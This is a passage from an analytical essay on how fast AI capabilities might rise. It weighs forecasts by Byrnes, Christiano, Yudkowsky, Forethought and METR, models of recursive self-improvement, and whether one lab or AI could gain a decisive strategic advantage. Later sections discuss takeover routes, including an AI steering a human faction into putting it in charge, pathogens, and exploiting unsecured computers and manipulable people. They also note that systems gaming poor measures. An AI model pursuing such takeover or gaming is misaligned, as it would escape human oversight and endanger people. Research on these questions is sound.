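This showed that a jump in test scores need not come from a sudden change inside the model. A dangerous ability could still arrive suddenly in practice, because many real tasks give no partial credit. An attack on a computer network may need twenty steps in a row to work, so gradual gains in accuracy at each step can lead to a sudden rise in successful attacks. Smooth measures of ability help mainly by giving warning, which they can do only if somebody knows how many steps the dangerous task has.

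The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The same problem affects a more recent measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For the AIs, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Raising the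 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Long horizons might shoot up for a different reason. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that many people expect a system that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks to manage tasks of several months too. A simple model shows why. Suppose a system makes m mistakes per hour, catches a share c of them, and fails if it misses even one. Its time horizon in hours is then

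H = 0.69 / (m × (1 − c))

If a system makes a mistake every two hours and catches 90% of them, its horizon is about 14 hours. If it catches 99%, the horizon is about 140 hours, and as the share it catches approaches 100%, the horizon grows without limit. The underlying skill improves smoothly throughout. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described something like this. He felt that the models of November 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones, but that many harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable.

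### A new kind of AI

These measurements all concern language models, so they may be irrelevant if Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI.

Byrnes expects that once the successor he imagines does anything that impresses people and looks like a step toward AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by other forecasters, AI researchers do millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that the new AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would take it from one to the other, perhaps in the same week. He expects this even without self-improvement, which would shorten the period only slightly.

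Byrnes expects a sudden arrival mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which leaves little to add once somebody has found it. He also contrasts brain-like AI with language models, which become useful early by imitating people, long before they could invent anything for themselves. A brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would look worse than existing products until it was almost finished. He argues that anything that stopped it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from doing impressive work. He challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would block only superintelligence, and would keep doing so through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

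In a long reply to Byrnes's post, a critic argued that the likely bottleneck is efficiency. The first version of the new method might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match an expert, and researchers would take a while to bring that down. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with a large data center would train an inefficient version that could do much of AI research. Developers would probably also combine early versions with language models, which would make them useful sooner and make the rise in ability more gradual. For AlphaZero, the critic estimated that getting from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which is not a trivial gap.

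This critic expected the transition to take from about six months to a few years, and gave some probability to a decade. The critic put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI could fully automate AI research, at about 10%. The critic gave about 3% to the pure "basement" scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. The critic also counted the huge investment in AI as modest evidence, roughly two to one, against Byrnes and Yudkowsky, because gradualists had predicted it and Byrnes and Yudkowsky's theory had not.

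Whether the ability would arrive suddenly depends largely on how many separate ideas the brain's design contains. Another participant suggested that there might be twenty, each hard to discover. Evolution proceeds by small steps that are each useful, so an AI with only some of the twenty should already be useful. But someone copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the original through a series of cruder working engines.

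Byrnes's estimate is very hard to check in advance, because he expects the new AI to look unimpressive until shortly before the end. Smooth progress in language models is therefore only weak evidence against his estimate, though it doesn't support it either. His figures come from a judgment about an algorithm that nobody has found.

### Fast is different from discontinuous

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous if a lot of it happens in a year but it passes through intermediate stages instead of arriving in one step. Astral Codex Ten, writing about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another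 year to become significantly superhuman.

Public language models have improved by degrees. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, the ECI. From the end of March 2025 to early March 2026, the highest score rose from about 145 to 159 in eight steps, seven of them from OpenAI models and one from Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest step was less than 3 points, about as large as the uncertainty in a single model's score. Of the two models that impressed Willison, GPT-5.2 raised the record by only about 2 points, with its Pro version, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 didn't set a record.

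Companies choose what to release and when, so one could have made a larger jump internally than its releases show. But the record passed from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in April 2025, back to Google DeepMind in November and to OpenAI again in December, which would be odd if either company had made a discovery that left the other far behind.

The slope of the line has changed, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company sped up once. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Progress was fairly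 steady before and after each change. If the doublings came from each company adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, they are not a reason to expect another.

### The Olympiad wager

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that could be settled before the end of the world, because their predictions for the near future were similar. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The winner would gain credit as a forecaster, but no money.

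In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won. If each man's number is taken as what his theory predicted, the evidence favors Yudkowsky's theory by

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who started with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would raise it to one in two. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might move him from 30% to 50%.

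That update looks too large in hindsight, because a worse version did come before the gold medal, as Christiano says it usually does. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored one point below gold, though they took days over some problems. Christiano was wrong about how soon the medal would come, which is evidence about speed but hardly any evidence of a discontinuity.

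### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its progress that no outsider could have compiled. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

loss = − average of log P(token that actually came next)

so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity, another name for nearly the same thing, is the number whose logarithm is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the explanation of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote that the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

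*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The data fit a sudden change in the rate of progress much better than a sudden jump. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' measure, this would put the latest models between four and five years ahead of the old trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump, and the lead built up over several models. However, the trend is only four years old, which makes it a poor basis for this comparison.

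The bend may have come from AI doing much of the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers' ideas and its supply of chips both kept growing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the bend came from an ordinary overhang of unused ideas and chips, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them up. Results from a few more models should show whether this is right.

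General ability also did not depart from its trend when the loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a December note from METR about this mismatch. The ECI and a second index, the MCI, stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from writing more tokens before they answer.

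Ability can also rise while pretraining loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss leaves out. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Someone would have needed to track both the loss and the indexes to see both the gain from GPT-4o to o3 and the bend of 2026.

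### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was bolder than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

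Part of the FrontierMath miss may come from the scoring, since a moderate gain in reliability can turn many failures into passes. The same may be true of the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Revenue is harder to explain this way, because it depends on what customers will pay for and not on how a benchmark is scored.

Soares's forecast requires only that mastery arrive faster than institutions can respond, which could happen even without a sudden jump. Gradual progress might give developers several chances to find and correct their mistakes, but only if each stage lasts long enough for them to study it. A law can take two years to write and bring into force. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points in the eleven months to March 2026. At that pace, a law drafted for one generation of models would first apply to models that score about 30 points higher.

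## Could AI that does AI research cause the jump?

If AI takes over AI research, each round of improvement might take less time than the last, so progress could speed up without any single great discovery. Soares considers this recursive self-improvement one possible route to the outcome he forecasts, while Byrnes thinks it would come too late to make much difference. *AI 2027* and researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, give it as the main reason to expect a rapid rise.

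In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes explains the disagreement with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect language models to reach superintelligence mostly think recalcitrance is high and rising steeply. In their view, AI can improve rapidly only if the effort grows even more steeply, which requires AI to supply it. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody finds the right kind of AI, so an ordinary number of human researchers could take it from there to superintelligence.

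Byrnes also doubts that an AI could become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre at everything else. He expects the skill to come from a general competence that extends to every other field, so an AI that could redesign itself would already be the system that Soares warned about. On this point he disagrees even with Yudkowsky, who has put a lot of weight on self-improvement because he thinks human brains are very inefficient at research and human institutions even more so.

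### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Forethought's model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begins when AI has automated AI research. It holds computing power fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. Let S be the quality of the software and E the total research effort so far. Then

S = E^r

and the AIs add to E at a rate proportional to S, because better software means more and better AI researchers. The number r measures the returns to research.

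To double S, the AIs have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, because the easy ideas go first. But the researchers are now twice as productive, so they supply the effort twice as fast. This gives

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When r is exactly 1, the effort required for the next doubling and the rate at which effort is supplied both double, so progress continues at a steady pace. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the effort and 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times the effort and 1.35 times as long.

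With r at 2, the tenth doubling takes about a twenty-third as long as the first, and with r at 0.7, over 14 times as long. If the formula held without limit, infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Forethought avoids this by assuming that software stops improving somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its starting point.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1, because automating research may speed it up greatly at the start. Suppose software used to double every six months and automation makes the next doubling eight times faster, so it takes about three weeks. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes longer, but the first year still brings about six doublings, which would have taken just over three years at the old pace. If r is 2, the software reaches its limit within three months.

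### How well does anyone know r?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, reviews estimates from a standard economic model of research that put substantial probability on values above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But the post considers the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommends experiments instead. Past records are hard to interpret because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so a statistical model can easily attribute progress to the researchers when it came from the chips.

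Forethought's simulation reflects this uncertainty. It gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial push and a 40% chance that it slows. The initial push raises the pace of progress to between 2 and 32 times the old pace. Over many runs with different values, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* finds about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress happen in one year or less, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. The chance of this happening within four months is about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten.

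About three years passed between GPT-3.5 and o3. Six years of progress would correspond to a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more chips. Forethought calculates that this could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

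A commenter on the same paper objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five AI lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. In other words, the percentages mostly restate the researchers' assumptions. They also apply only once an AI matches top human experts in every part of AI research, so they give no date for a jump.

### Chips, training runs and stubborn tasks

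Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If AI labor and experiments are equally important, useful effort grows as the square root of each:

effort = labor^½ × experiments^½

With the number of experiments fixed, doubling S now multiplies effort by only 1.41. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. At an r of 1.5, that ratio would be 1.12 instead of 0.79. Even this formula may overstate progress, since it assumes that extra thought can always make up for missing experiments.

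Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that there are ways around the shortage. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past. If software that is twice as good lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the second factor grows along with the first and the dividing line returns to 1. This reply works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it is much weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only at full scale, because the largest training run uses the whole data center however efficient it is.

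Training time would also slow progress, since training a leading model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training. But a lab that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. A lab can avoid the wait by improving an existing model through post-training. Byrnes thinks the brain-like AI he envisions would largely avoid long training times, and that training it from nothing to the level of an adult human would take perhaps a couple of weeks.

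Some work may also resist automation. If AI speeds up a fraction a of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If half the work is automated, the whole can go at most twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this point about coding, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his model. Critics usually reply that the share of work that is automated keeps rising. Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

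Partial automation can matter too. With 90% of the work automated, the formula allows nearly a tenfold speed-up. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

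The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

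When the team included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models' scores alone would fit a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that explanation much less plausible.

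METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The twofold figure therefore deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, but less than a result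 whose data other researchers could reanalyze.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger one for the researchers. She is at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Progress comes from both software and computing power. If computing power used to supply between a third and a half of progress and still grows at the old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty. If labor and experiments matter equally, researchers need a speed-up of about the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 because the remaining ideas are harder to find after several months of faster progress.

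Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at a factor of about 12, but this is weak confirmation because METR's earlier work suggests that people answer such questions poorly. The calculation also supports both sides, since it suggests that AI already does an enormous amount of useful research work, but that a tenfold increase in labor only doubles progress when computing power grows as before.

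We also can't tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. Researchers would have to check whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve, after allowing for new chips. Cotra thinks continued compounding is a reasonable default, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data on one company is weak support for that extrapolation. The data are stronger evidence against Byrnes's view that language models will only ever be research tools of the same kind as a programming library. If language models can speed up researchers tenfold, they might also help find the new kind of AI that he expects.

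### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI doing the research must be a plausible cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus for selling shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it wrote that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements are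 compatible because the document covers a single model, while the amended prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go.

Based on METR's evidence, Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the early warning threshold. A threshold that counts expected progress is useful because it can give warning before the acceleration arrives. It also means that the announcement is a forecast by a company with far better information than its readers have, and is only weak additional evidence that the acceleration has happened.

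### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that he had changed his mind over the previous three months about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

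Patel's main argument comes from mathematics, where models went from failing at school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the models prove things well but show little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI lab mostly wants a method that improves its models, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Much of the work is combining known ideas and testing them persistently. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers already had one of its main ingredients, and a friend of his at an AI lab believes they could have invented it two years sooner.

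Testing a new training method may take far more computing power than checking a proof, which weakens the comparison. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for improvements that show up in small experiments, and the shortage of chips could still hold back the others.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is more demanding than the event Patel forecasts for 2030, so their timelines probably differ by less than ten years. Both men in the debate thought that even a 20% chance called for serious planning, which seems right, since that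 is a high chance for something so drastic.

### From AI research to biology

Byrnes expects an AI that masters AI research to be capable of mastering biology too. Patel doesn't think it has to be capable of both. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't edit Patel's videos. He expects a similarly narrow AI that is very good at AI research to build general successors.

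For language models, the experiments on transfer between fields support Patel's version. Training on mathematics and code improved performance in other fields unevenly, so training a system mainly to write code and run machine-learning experiments would probably not also make it a great biologist. It would know the biology it had read in pre-training, but to go beyond that it would have to build a system that was better at biology.

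AI that does AI research could discover a better learning method, which might then work in any field. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. A successor that used such a method to learn biology from the published literature would closely fit Soares's description. The AI could also run targeted training, producing exercises, graders and data for biology as human developers now do for programming. Soares would then be wrong that the system would "probably" lack explicit training, but the resulting system could be just as dangerous.

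Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's, argues that either way the hard part is defining what to improve, because a system that pursues a poor measure will learn to game it. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in any other subject.

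But filtering can't supply measurements that nobody has made. An automated researcher could train a successor that learns more from each experiment on living cells, and it could probably make fast progress in the parts of physics that depend on mathematics and simulation. For much of biology, though, somebody would still have to grow the cells and wait for the results. METR's twofold figure covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether progress on such experiments has sped up.

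## Would one system outrun every rival?

If a state could contain the first dangerous AI with a slightly weaker AI of its own, no single system would threaten the whole world. Soares answered this objection only with his comparison between humans and other animals.

Humans' lead over chimpanzees shows that a huge lead is possible, but chimpanzees were in a much worse position than a rival lab is because they couldn't copy our ancestors' advances. AI companies read one another's research papers and hire one another's engineers. Human nations are probably a better comparison, since they also borrow from their rivals all the time, and none of them has ever conquered the whole world.

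In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Soares's forecast could come true with a somewhat smaller lead. A system able to kill most people with a pathogen would threaten the whole world even if it couldn't run the world afterward, and a rival AI of equal ability might not be able to stop the disease.

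### What a lead in time is worth

In some historical cases that Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to his chapter on the subject. How much such a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. If the second project follows the same path as the first, and ability doubles at a steady rate, then

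leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If ability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the leader about 90 times as capable. A second project could therefore be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence, even if the second has already begun its own rapid rise.

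Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI develops gradually. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also borrowed chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead has about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then.

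The leading lab could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything that others published and keep its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo thought a gradual takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving one project a decisive strategic advantage.

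Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related by

lead in time = extra ideas / ideas the follower finds per year

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If the follower finds 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the follower finds 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The leader can stay three years ahead only if its stock of secrets also grows tenfold, which would happen if each lab relied entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares the labs to two identical cars that speed up on the same ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, everyone speeds up together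 and most of the lead in time disappears.

This correction also affects the factor of 90, which assumes that the lead stays at three months while the doubling time falls to two weeks. If the lead also shrinks to two weeks, the leader is only twice as capable. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. A company whose own AI did most of its research could reach that share if it kept the results to itself. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are an early sign of this secrecy.

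### How much better would it have to be?

In a note that Grace published with her guide, Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread worldwide because the inventor gains more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

The requirement is less extreme now because AI companies have grown much bigger since 2014. A company with a $50 billion budget would need only a 200-fold increase in productivity to do the same amount of work. A 90-fold lead in ability over the nearest rival would approach that if productivity rose in proportion to ability, but nobody has shown that it does.

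One reader of Grace's guide objected that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the world. It might only need to overpower the world's armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm rob everyone else.

Other readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men twice defeated millions. Critics pointed out that epidemics and local rebels helped the Spanish a great deal. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have help too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one side took the AI's advice and the AI somehow ended up in charge. The example suggests that a much smaller lead is enough when the opposition is divided, although the two sides in these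 conquests had barely heard of each other.

### The gaps in late 2026

No company has a large lead among released models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of ability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the top than at any time since February.

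User ratings are close too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Elo scores based on people's choices between two models' answers. In March, Anthropic was first with 1,503 and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. A 22-point difference means people would choose Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53% of the time. These ratings are only weak evidence about dangerous abilities, since people who compare chat answers rarely test for them.

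The objection that Soares anticipated works only if a state has an AI almost as good as the leader's. The United States could perhaps take over an American lab, but China would have to rely on its own models. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A seven-month lead would make the leader's AI 3.4 times as capable if ability doubles every four months, and more than 30,000 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. A lag that China can tolerate today could therefore become overwhelming in a fast takeoff, unless the lag shrank.

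Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would let many more organizations defend themselves. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on December 3 the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of four months since January. On skills relevant to hacking, the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

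Open models may be further behind than the headline figures indicate. *How far behind are open models?* finds that they trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private tests. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions, or the training data may have included those questions.

All these comparisons leave out most of what companies keep to themselves. The lead that matters is

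actual lead = lead among released models + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

If two companies' public models are equally good, but one company waits six months to release its best model and the other waits two, the first is four months ahead. Outsiders rarely know either delay. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR measured faster progress at Anthropic than the company's own published figure showed, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. But METR examined only Anthropic, so its results can't show how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss suggests that its progress also sped up in 2026.

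One company can also jump ahead with a single model. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyzes such a jump by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers whether the jump came from Anthropic training an unusually large model for the first time, in which case later models would improve more slowly again. It also considers whether Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. Rivals with enough chips could match a one-time increase in size much more easily than a secret method.

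### Using up the opportunities first

A modest lead could still be dangerous if the world were full of easy ways to gain power that nobody had used. *Foom & Doom 1* calls these opportunities "free energy", a term Byrnes takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano. They include profitable deals that nobody has made, unsecured computers that nobody has hacked, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking, since a superintelligence would see opportunities where a person sees none.

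Christiano hopes that before a dangerous AI arrives, aligned AIs will have used up most of the opportunities it could exploit to grow explosively. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he writes that no single dramatic act would be necessary. Aligned AIs could also do alignment research and demonstrate the risks convincingly. By the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects other AIs to have either killed people in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human technology. He still thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt coup by AI systems.

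Byrnes replies that every big improvement in AI creates new free energy. Even if moderately capable AIs spread around the world for five years and took every opportunity they could find, a superintelligence that arrived afterward could outbid or crush them all, because it would find opportunities they had missed. Byrnes thinks adding more stages wouldn't prevent this, because at least one would still be large enough for a new system to overpower everything before it.

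Whether he is right depends on how many stages there are. Suppose the whole rise multiplies ability by 1,000 in k equal steps. Then

increase per step = 1,000^(1/k)

If a roughly thousandfold gain in ability came in five equal steps, each would multiply ability by 4. With twenty steps, each would multiply it by only 1.4. If the steps are unequal, at least one is bigger than this. Christiano's argument requires gradual progress, which Byrnes considers implausible because he expects a new kind of AI to go from useless to superintelligent within two years. Language models have improved in much smaller steps, so Byrnes's reply is weaker if superintelligence comes from them. Christiano's argument also requires each step to last long enough for people to act on it. A company can release a slightly better model every month, but many hospitals and power companies take longer than that to update their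 computers.

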